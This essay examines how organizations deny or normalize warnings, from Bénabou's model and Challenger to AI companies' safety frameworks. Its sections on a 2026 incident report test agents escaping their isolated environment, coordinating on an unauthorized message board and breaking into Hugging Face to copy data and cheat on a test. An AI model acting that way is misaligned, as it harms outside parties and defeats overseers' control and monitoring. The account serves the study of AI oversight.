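The players are members of a group with a joint project. They all see a signal, which is good with probability q and otherwise bad. The project's value, θ, is θH after good news and θL after bad news. People who see bad news can face it or deny it, which means ignoring it, explaining it away or putting it out of mind. Each then decides whether to work on the project, at a cost of c. At the end, each person receives

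θ × [α × own work + (1 − α) × others' average work]

where work counts as 1 and not working as 0. The share α measures how far a person's result depends on their own work, so 1 − α measures how far it depends on everyone else's.

While they wait for the result, people feel hope or dread about it, and s measures how much those feelings count compared with the result itself. Bénabou chooses the values so that people who get bad news work only if they deny it. Denial therefore gives them hope but leads them to work on a bad project.

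Other people's choices affect how attractive denial is. If their misguided work does harm (θL is below zero in Bénabou's model), a realist foresees the damage, which makes the truth more painful and denial more attractive. If their misguided work still helps the group, as when a losing sports team keeps trying, their optimism makes the truth easier to bear. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

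The same group can settle into either shared realism or shared denial, for some range of s, if

(1 − q) × (θH − θL) < (1 − α) × (−θL)

The right side is the harm a person suffers when the others deny bad news. The left side reflects how tempted the person would be to believe in the project even without that harm.

Take two business partners whose results depend equally on their own work and each other's, so α is 0.5. Good news has a probability of 90%. The project is worth 10 after good news and −10 after bad news, work costs 1, and feelings count half as much as results. The left side is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the right side is 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the condition holds. (The example leaves out two features of the full model, the discounting of later payoffs and any direct cost of denial.) When bad news arrives, one partner's payoffs are:

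| Choice | If the other partner faces the news | If the other partner denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Face it | 0 | −5 result, −2.5 dread: total −7.5 |
| Deny it | −1 work, −5 result, +5 hope: total −1 | −1 work, −10 result, +4 hope: total −7 |

A partner who normally faces facts gets a value of 5 from hope, because they fully trust their own optimism and look forward to a result of 10. A habitual denier gets only 4, because they know they tend to deny bad news and allow for a 10% chance that the news was really bad.

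Denial lowers a partner's payoff by 6, through work and losses, whatever the other partner does. If the other partner is a realist, denial improves the denier's feelings by 5, which isn't enough to make up for that. If the other partner is also a denier, it improves them by 6.5, because it replaces 2.5 of dread with 4 of hope. So neither two realists nor two deniers have a reason to change, even though the deniers each end up with −7 instead of 0. Both patterns are stable if s is between about 0.46 and 0.6. Below that range only realism is stable, and above it only denial is.

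Terrible news can end shared denial. If bad news meant the project was worth −20, a person working with a denier would get −15 by accepting the news and −17.5 by denying it too. But Bénabou shows that worse news can also push a realistic group into denial when its members' outcomes depend heavily on one another, or when they had been very sure of success. In a hierarchy, subordinates tend to adopt their managers' beliefs, because managers' mistakes hurt subordinates more than subordinates' mistakes hurt managers.

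Bénabou acknowledged that no formal study had yet measured motivated thinking across a whole firm. The best evidence in the article comes from the American housing bubble. Mid-level managers who turned mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries, and slower to sell as prices fell. This suggests that they did not privately expect a crash.

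AI companies have some of the features that Bénabou associates with collective delusion. They work on a new and complex technology that is likely to bring large profits but has a small chance of causing disaster, and many employees have much of their wealth in company shares. But in his model, denial spreads because reckless colleagues harm one another. If a dangerous release would mostly hurt strangers, an employee has less to dread from colleagues' recklessness. The model may describe what happens between companies better than what happens within them. A chief executive who thinks rivals will build a dangerous system anyway may gain only dread from taking the danger seriously.

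### Disbelieving a warning and knowingly denying it

Some leaders believe a warning and deny it in public. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examines how well the oil company Exxon, later ExxonMobil, understood climate change. It covers 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers. Together these contain 16 temperature projections that company scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. Twelve came from models that those scientists built or ran, usually with outside researchers.

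Supran and colleagues found that between 63% and 83% of Exxon's projections were accurate, meaning statistically consistent with what later happened. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as in independent research. Exxon's scientists also rejected the idea of a coming ice age and predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. But in public, the company stressed the uncertainties and disparaged climate models.

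The projections are good evidence of what Exxon's scientists knew, but weaker evidence of what its executives believed. A 1982 briefing containing one of the projections circulated widely among the company's managers, but a manager could have read it and still found reasons to doubt it, in the way Kunda describes. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to lawsuits over the industry's conduct, which is a possible conflict of interest, but anyone can compare the projections with the temperature record.

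What people do with their own money often reveals more about their beliefs than what they say. What the mortgage managers did with their own houses suggests that they did disbelieve the danger. If an AI company publicly called a model harmless while paying for exceptional security around it, its leaders would probably believe the warning. More evidence, or having people with less at stake judge the warning, might help leaders who don't believe it, but would do little about leaders who already do. Penalties for misleading the public make more sense for that second group.

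### Doubt and alarm about AI

Motivated reasoning can also make people too alarmed. A safety researcher whose salary, reputation and friendships depend on AI being dangerous has a reason to scrutinize frightening evidence less, just as an executive who owns shares has a reason to scrutinize reassuring evidence less. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* complained of "fearmongering narratives" and argued that talk of all-powerful machines helps technology firms attract investment and avoid regulation. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the journal could not have had the expertise to dismiss leading scientists such as Stuart Russell so confidently.

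The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has looked for the causes of the disagreement. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament the institute ran in 2022 for experts on threats to humanity and for "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The experts were much more worried about AI than the superforecasters were. In April and May 2023 the institute followed up with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 22 people from both sides, who spent dozens of hours reading and arguing.

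At the end of the project described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. Participants also looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the work in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

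Honest people with such different starting points would also stay far apart, so this stubbornness need not be motivated reasoning on either side. Suppose both groups saw evidence that was ten times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't. Someone who began at 0.12% should move to about 1.2%, and someone who began at 20% should move to about 71%. To bring the sceptic up to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't.

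The sceptics' views about the distant future also suggest that their doubts aren't simply wishful thinking. Asked about the next thousand years, they gave a median probability of 30% that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, compared with the concerned group's 40%. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, highlights this partial agreement. People who were avoiding the thought of an AI disaster probably wouldn't have answered 30%. Their disagreement with the concerned group seems to be largely about speed. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, likewise traces the dispute over existential risk mainly to different assumptions about cause and effect, such as whether designers can control what emerges in a complex system.

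If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, even the sceptics' 0.12% probability would mean almost ten million expected deaths, enough to justify many precautions.

### How the forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the tournament's earliest predictions. It reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have answers, and that AI progressed much faster than either group had expected. On four measures of AI ability, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

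Most superforecasters had no obvious stake in slow AI progress. Their error suggests that people can badly underestimate AI without any motive to do so, just by expecting the near future to resemble the recent past. That expectation usually works well. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

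Overall, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Participants who did well on the short-term questions were about as worried about long-term risks as those who did badly. The results are a good reason to distrust confident predictions that AI will stay weak, but they can't show whose estimate of catastrophe is right.

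These studies compared experts with generalists, so they can't show how a financial stake in AI affects belief. A more direct test would be to ask AI company employees for anonymous risk estimates and compare the answers of those who hold a lot of company stock with the answers of those who hold little, or to question the same employees before and after they leave. Even then, people who think AI is safe may be more willing to join a company and keep its shares, so researchers would need to follow people over time.

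### Two disputed alarms

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fluent text. It released only a small version at first, fearing that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity and of keeping the model from researchers who could study it. In August, two computer science graduates had published their own copy of the full-sized model, so withholding the original could then prevent very little misuse.

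The absence of serious misuse does not prove that the caution was pointless, since the full model was unavailable for most of those nine months. OpenAI had also presented the staged release as an experiment under uncertainty and did not claim that disaster was likely. Delaying a research model with no paying customers cost little. Suppose the delay cost $1 million and would have prevented a tenth of a possible $200 million harm. It was then worthwhile if the chance of that harm was above 5%. A critic who thought the chance was 1% could reasonably have favoured immediate release, and may well have been right given how limited GPT-2 was. People later used far better models to write spam and propaganda, so OpenAI had identified a real danger, though probably too early.

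The 2023 pause letter is harder to judge. On 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. The leading laboratories carried on, and Musk started his own AI company that year.

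The signatories hadn't predicted a catastrophe within those six months, so the absence of one didn't prove them wrong. They wanted time for laboratories to agree on shared safety rules before their systems became more powerful. Critics had better grounds for doubting that a pause would work. It would have had to cover every leading laboratory, nobody had a tested way to check compliance, and six months was very little time to write the rules and put them into practice. Other critics, among them Timnit Gebru, objected that the letter drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. Someone could therefore have taken the danger seriously and still declined to sign, because the pause seemed unlikely to reduce it much.

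The letter gave no probability of harm and no date by which to expect it, so readers cannot use it to check whether the signatories or the companies that ignored them were right. By contrast, the superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of the Olympiad gold it later won learned within three years that they had been too sceptical.

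## How the absence of disaster turns an alarm into a routine

Decision makers can believe a warning and still stop responding to it. Engineers notice something the design didn't allow for, report it, study it and go ahead. If no disaster follows, they have a precedent for going ahead the next time, and they come to treat a departure from a safety norm as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 although engineers had argued against launching the night before.

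### O-rings and the Challenger launch

The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings, but after the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them. They worked out how much erosion a ring could suffer and still seal, concluded that there was a safety margin, and cleared the shuttle to fly again.

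More damage turned up on later flights. In Vaughan's account, engineers and managers each time recorded the problem as a risk, analysed it, formally accepted it and launched. They then judged the next case against the damage they had already accepted, and by 1985 they expected some erosion. Nobody had to hide anything or break a rule, because NASA's procedures let managers accept a known risk after a review.

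Vaughan also explains why so many warning signs did not cause alarm. Flights without damage followed flights with damage, so the problem seemed to come and go. In January 1985, after record cold in Florida, a launch with the joints at 53°F (12°C) produced the worst gas leak up to then. Engineers suspected the cold, but they thought such weather was unlikely to return soon.

Freezing temperatures were forecast for the launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, told NASA by teleconference that the rings sealing the booster joints might fail. They advised waiting until the joints were at least as warm as on the coldest earlier launch, a year before. NASA's managers challenged their reasoning. Thiokol's managers then asked for a break to talk privately, overruled their engineers and approved the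 launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready before a flight, but on the night before the Challenger launch its engineers had to show that the boosters weren't ready. Nobody had launched a shuttle in such cold, so there was little evidence. Normally that would have been a reason to wait, but now it counted against the engineers who wanted to wait. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, attribute this reversal to a launch schedule that had already slipped several times.

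The engineers had better evidence than they presented. The discussion centred on flights with damaged rings, which made the link to cold hard to see because some of that damage had happened in warm weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. All four launches with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300.

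### Four mechanisms

Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms from Vaughan's work and later research on accidents:

- Production pressure is the pull of schedules, revenue and rivalry, which makes safety checks look like delays.
- False assurance from past success means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.
- Structural secrecy keeps the full picture from people who could act on it.
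- Independent oversight weakens as regulators come to cooperate with, and rely on, the companies they regulate.

All four contributed to the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. When Airbus announced a more efficient rival, Boeing put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. This was quicker and cheaper, and spared airlines expensive simulator training. The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. During development Boeing gave the software more power and let it rely on a single sensor, and its engineers judged each change acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. When the agency's engineers raised concerns, their managers overruled them.

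Boeing also relied on a safe record from another aircraft. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), Boeing told regulators that the software's success in a military tanker was enough evidence, although the version in the 737 MAX differed in important ways. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

Informal workarounds can also cause structural secrecy, as they did at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979. Operators there had become used to dealing with small faults on the spot, without reporting or analysing them. They had a sensible reason, since they could not have run the plant if they had treated every fault as a possible crisis. But nobody with the authority to change the plant could see how often faults occurred.

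Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalization in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. They chose the three disasters they studied because investigators had documented them unusually well, and they acknowledge that such cases can't show how often drift ends in failure. Organizations also relax safety rules for good reasons. If a hospital finds that 99% of a monitor's alarms come from loose wires, its nurses have learned why most of the alarms are harmless and should respond to them differently. Nurses may be drifting if they know only that no patient has died so far.

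### The amoral calculator

Vaughan concluded from her Challenger research that the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe. She had expected to find that they had broken rules under pressure, but they had mostly followed them. Many people explain disasters more simply, by assuming that managers were what sociologists call "amoral calculators", who knew about the danger, compared it with the cost of safety and chose the money.

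Fines may deter managers who knowingly take risks for gain, but those who sincerely think the risk is negligible don't expect to be fined. They need something that interrupts their routine, such as a review by someone who wasn't involved in approving the previous ten flights.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, thought Vaughan gave culture too much weight and power too little. Thiokol's engineers had not come to see the cold as normal. They objected, and their superiors overruled them. During the private discussion, a senior Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol also didn't want to lose NASA, an important customer. Vaughan's explanation is therefore more convincing for the years of small approvals than for the final night, when at least some people seem to have known they were choosing between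 safety and the schedule.

The best-known example of amoral calculation is also less clear than it seems, because the document behind it may not show why the company acted as it did. Ford's Pinto, a small car of the 1970s, could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* publicized a Ford memo that compared $137 million for safety improvements with $49.5 million for the deaths, injuries and burned vehicles they would prevent, counting each death as $200,000. But the legal scholar Gary Schwartz explained in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that Ford wrote the memo for a federal regulator and used the regulator's own figure for a death. The memo was about fuel leaks in rollovers across American vehicles, and Ford didn't use it to design the Pinto.

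### How much a safe record is worth

NASA's managers were right to take some comfort from past success. Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Suppose an engineer thought before the first flight that the shuttle would fail on either 1% or 10% of flights, and considered the two rates equally likely. The expected risk on the first flight would then be 5.5%, the average of the two.

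A shuttle with a 1% failure rate has a 0.99^24, or 79%, chance of completing 24 flights without a failure. At a 10% failure rate the chance is 0.90^24, or 8%. After 24 successes, the probability of the higher rate is therefore

0.080 / (0.080 + 0.786) ≈ 9%

There is now a 9% chance that the risk per flight is 10% and a 91% chance that it is 1%, so the expected risk on the next flight is about 1.8%. The engineer should be about a third as worried as at the start.

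But 1.8% is one flight in 55. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission, found that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle as low as 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. To support the managers' figure with 95% confidence from flights alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights in a row without a loss. It had 24, too few to rule out even an 11% failure rate.

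The calculation so far treats every safe return as equally reassuring. If damage is more common on a dangerous shuttle than on a safe one, it should make engineers more worried even when the crew comes home. Suppose a shuttle with a 1% failure rate would return with damaged rings on 10% of its successful flights, and one with a 10% failure rate on 30%. Seven damaged flights out of 24 are then about 30 times as likely on the dangerous shuttle, which more than outweighs the evidence of safety from 24 successful returns. The probability of the higher failure rate rises to 76%, and the expected risk on the next flight rises to 7.8%, which is higher than it was before the first flight.

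The damage percentages are invented, and different ones would give a different answer. If damage were equally common on safe and dangerous shuttles, seeing it would leave the engineer's estimate of the risk at 1.8%. NASA's engineers needed to know how common damage was on each kind of shuttle, and they could not find that out by counting safe landings.

A safe record is also weaker evidence when conditions change. The air was about 36°F (2°C) when Challenger took off, far colder than on any earlier launch. If an engineer thought there was an even chance that such cold made the earlier flights irrelevant, their estimate of the risk would double from 1.8% to about 3.7%. Even that is too low, because it ignores the damage on all four of the coldest earlier flights.

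A more capable AI model changes the conditions under which a safety record was built. A company may have tested 24 models in an isolated environment without any getting out. If none was skilled enough to find a way out, the record shows only that the environment could hold weak models. A record is more useful for dangers that don't grow with ability, such as a model giving out-of-date medical advice.

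Frequent, small releases help because each model resembles the last and a problem may show up while it is still minor. But a company that always compares a new model with the previous one may never notice how different its models have become from the ones that first gave it confidence. NASA's engineers had the same difficulty when they compared each damaged O-ring with the damage they had already accepted.

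### Applying the theory to AI companies

Barkett and colleagues describe their September 2026 paper as the first sustained attempt to apply Vaughan's theory to frontier AI. They find all four mechanisms in the industry. Companies and countries compete to be first, so people who want to delay a release have to win the argument against people who want speed. When earlier releases cause no catastrophe, staff take that as proof that their tests work. Safety researchers, product teams and executives see different information. The companies also write, run and enforce most of the safety tests that could stop them.

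The theory requires a norm to deviate from. NASA's written specifications defined how the joints should behave, and engineers could measure how far the damage departed from them. The leading AI companies are little more than a decade old, and their safety frameworks date only from 2023. Barkett and colleagues argue that this makes the problem worse, because whatever the industry does becomes the standard. That may be true, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because an investigator can't easily tell whether people abandoned a standard if none existed.

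Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers have resigned in protest and companies have revised their safety rules, which fits the theory but would also fit companies learning under difficult conditions. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether the revisions follow new safety evidence or competitors' moves. They also concede that people in AI are much more aware of the dangers than people at NASA or Boeing were. They believe awareness won't prevent drift if the organization stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

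Kroll and colleagues apply the same research to AI systems already in use, and draw different conclusions about where the danger lies. In one example, a program meant to find patients who needed extra care used past spending to measure illness. Black patients in America spend less on healthcare than white patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is a disaster in itself, and think speculation about future systems distracts from hazards in real organizations. But they agree with Barkett and colleagues that a system can fail even if every part has passed its tests. So people who disagree about how powerful AI will become can still agree about how an organization loses sight of a risk.

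Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's Hugging Face incident as evidence that their concern is no longer hypothetical. The incident was a serious failure, but whether the company had drifted towards it depends on what its staff noticed beforehand and what they decided to do.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, including one it had no plans to release. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own using software tools. Some of them left the environment that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. They copied private data in an attempt to cheat on the test. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

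Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. *New York Times* reporters saw the emails, and their story also ran in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). According to the story, the executives replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The two employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

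OpenAI published its own account of later events on 26 August 2026, in a technical report and in a summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together with the *Times* story, they give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Two employees saw too little monitoring of models in testing | Executives said the tests had to stay on schedule |
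| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and forbidden access to the internet | The leaders of the July response did not learn how serious this was |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–6 July | An internal service failed under heavy use by agents, and responders found that someone or something had taken control of it | They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with new protections |
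| 7 July | The new protections were in place | OpenAI resumed the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI did not notice that its agents were breaking into Hugging Face | The tests continued |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to the connection with Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

The first break-in came about six and a half weeks after the observations in late May and two weeks after the June alert. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

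The technical report contains an example of structural secrecy. By 27 June, incident responders at OpenAI had worked out that agents were using an improvised message board. But OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, more than a week later, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the board or what the agents' messages meant.

OpenAI accepts some of the blame. It says in its summary that weaknesses in how it responded to early warning signs, and passed them on, contributed to the incident, and that in hindsight some of those signs "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, uses the weaker "could have". OpenAI also says it was already using software to monitor the written reasoning of many models in training, but not of the agents in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the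 security team more than a day before the break-in. This supports the two employees' complaint, at least as the *Times* described it, although the full emails are not public.

OpenAI disputes that it ignores such warnings. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the *Times* story, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company takes every safety report seriously, has channels for raising concerns and acts at once on flaws that outside researchers report, but needs to improve faster. The researchers in the story said that OpenAI had at first disregarded their findings.

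*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports that other employees were raising security concerns before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five people. When the company disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, several former employees said they weren't surprised. Hindsight may have strengthened that reaction, and the device has little to do with testing AI agents. But four years of complaints without a public disaster would have given executives plenty of opportunity to get used to them.

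### What the outside inquiry could examine

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study what its agents had done. Two came from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

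The investigators could say very little about why people at OpenAI had let the tests continue. OpenAI set the study period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the emails and the observations in May. That period included the alert of 27 June, but nearly all the records they reviewed came from 7 July or later. Their agreement with OpenAI also covered only the agents' behaviour. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, lists what they did not assess, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company investigated the incident. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking it was not part of their job.

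Jackson and Ford (2026) object in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that a company with a great deal at stake chose its own investigators and decided what they could see. The three investigators had no access to the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. They received much of the fuller data only on their last visit, and had so much to read that they relied heavily on AI, including one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it.

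METR takes no payment from companies for such work, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR also admits that it considered whether a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some decisions about wording and redaction. It stands by its findings and praises OpenAI for sharing more data than the company first planned. These terms are reasonable for a study of how agents behave, but the public still has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the decisions people made between late May and early July.

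### Normalization, trade-off or overload

Different people made these decisions, perhaps for different reasons. The executives' reported reply to the two emails looks most like a deliberate trade-off, because they gave the release date as their reason for pressing on. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, blames greed and compares the case to the Ford Pinto. But the reply doesn't show that the executives believed the danger was serious and accepted it anyway. They may have thought the existing monitoring was good enough. It would help to know whether the employees warned that agents might attack other companies or asked more generally for better monitoring, and whether anyone compared the cost of that monitoring with the harm it might prevent.

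Normalization is harder to establish. At NASA, investigators could read four years of documents in which engineers cited earlier damage as a reason to accept new damage. OpenAI's published record covers several weeks, and it doesn't show whether the staff who handled the June alert knew what another team had seen in May. If they didn't, the lack of harm in May can't have reassured them.

They may instead have become used to models that cheat. OpenAI describes cheating as a common problem in training and testing, and says it has fixed the vast majority of the cheats it has found. In a hacking test, an agent that did something forbidden could easily have looked like one more case of cheating. The decision to resume testing on 7 July resembles NASA's approvals more closely. Responders found a fault, repaired it and carried on, but the agents' behaviour was a warning about more than that fault.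 OpenAI says nobody yet understood what the message board and the internet access implied about its ability to contain its models.

Overload could also explain the decision in June. People on call have to judge many alerts quickly, often with little information. 27 June and 4 July were both Saturdays, and 4 July was also a national holiday, so fewer people may have been at work. OpenAI hasn't published how many alerts its staff were handling or how many turned out to be harmless.

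Ignoring most alerts may be sensible. Suppose pausing a test costs $200,000, one alert in 1,000 precedes an incident costing $100 million, and a pause would prevent half the harm on average. Pausing is then worthwhile only if the chance of an incident exceeds 0.4%, so staff should let the test continue after a typical alert, which carries a 0.1% chance. But the responders on 27 June had investigated and found agents communicating in a way nobody had authorized. If this raised the chance of an incident to even 1%, they should have paused the test. Whether they made a mistake therefore depends on how unusual their discovery was at the time.

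The published evidence best supports the view that the executives made a trade-off, and that the staff who handled the alerts communicated poorly and were perhaps overloaded. To show normalization, an investigator would need the notes from 27 June and 7 July. Vaughan's theory fits well if the notes cite earlier incidents that did no harm, but overload is more likely if they contain only a hurried judgement that the test could continue.

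OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident and changed what responders should do when they are unsure. After the most severe alerts, they should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof back on whoever wants to continue, as NASA's normal procedure did before the night of the teleconference. The rule also helps when staff are overloaded, since a test no longer continues just because nobody has had time to understand the alert. But it would have stopped the test on 27 June only if OpenAI had classified that alert as one of the most severe.

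## How safety frameworks are rewritten when results are alarming

OpenAI's new pause rule takes effect only if someone classifies an alert as severe. Safety frameworks also depend on judgement, because a company's staff must decide whether a model has reached a threshold. If an honest judgement would delay a release, they may look for another way to interpret the result, or the company may rewrite the framework.

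### From a test result to a decision

On paper, the company names a dangerous ability, tests the model for it and compares the result with a threshold. If the model has crossed the threshold, the company adds the safeguards it promised, or holds the model back until it can. Whether an alarming result leads to action depends on what the company measures, who judges the result, where the threshold lies, what the company must do when a model crosses it, and whether the company can change the rule.

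According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, several recent disputes centered on these points. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to safety policies and openly criticizes the companies.

One dispute was over whether Google's existing risk evaluations covered an update to its Gemini 3 model. On 12 February 2026 Google updated the model's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had committed in its framework to new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had done further tests and found the mode safe. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Gallagher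 took as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on a new model. Outsiders could not check how thorough Google's extra tests were.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had set a numerical threshold. Its August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and said the limit didn't apply to a coding model. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

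A precise threshold is easy to game, though a score just under it doesn't prove that anyone did. Suppose the limit is 50%, a model really lies 52% of the time, and each run of the test has a typical error of two points. A single run will score under the limit about 16% of the time. If the company runs the test five times and reports the lowest score, the model will pass 58% of the time.

OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what its framework required once a model crossed a threshold. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developers didn't intend. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous", though two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought it was clear. OpenAI said the safeguards applied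 only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. Under that reading, the requirement may never apply, because OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure that ability.

Small concessions add up, as they do when news passes through layers of management. If an alarming result has a 10% chance of losing its force at each of the five points, it has only a 59% chance of keeping that force through all five.

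### What OpenAI's framework obliges

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined OpenAI's April 2025 framework in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They sorted its provisions by whether each requires, encourages, allows, discourages or rules out an action by the company. They also compared the risks the framework covers with a large catalogue of AI risks.

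An analysis of OpenAI's safety framework found that it calls for evaluating only a small minority of catalogued AI risks. According to the analysis, the framework encourages the company to deploy systems with a "Medium" ability to enable severe harm, which means more than 1,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and lets the chief executive deploy even more dangerous ones. An internal safety group advises, but the chief executive or an appointee makes the final decision.

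The title is literally true, since a rule that one person can override guarantees nothing. But such a rule can still influence decisions, and an analysis of the text can show only what it allows a company to do, not what the company will do. In 2026, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical even though this set back its own plans somewhat.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) also gives the final decision to the chief executive and a designated safety officer together. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, need to approve a risk report only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

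### Showing danger and ruling it out

A company's response to an alarming result depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A company that acts only when someone has shown that the model is dangerous will release it as usual, while a company that must first rule out the danger will add safeguards. The two rules lead to different decisions only when it is unclear whether the model is dangerous.

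As models improve, easy tests leave companies unsure about more of them. A model that fails an easy test of research skill can't be a capable researcher, but one that passes may or may not be able to do a researcher's job. Companies can write harder tests, though these take time and a new model may soon pass them too.

In October 2024, Anthropic's framework began to require the company to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. One threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to explain how the model might pursue harmful goals and how the company had dealt with that danger.

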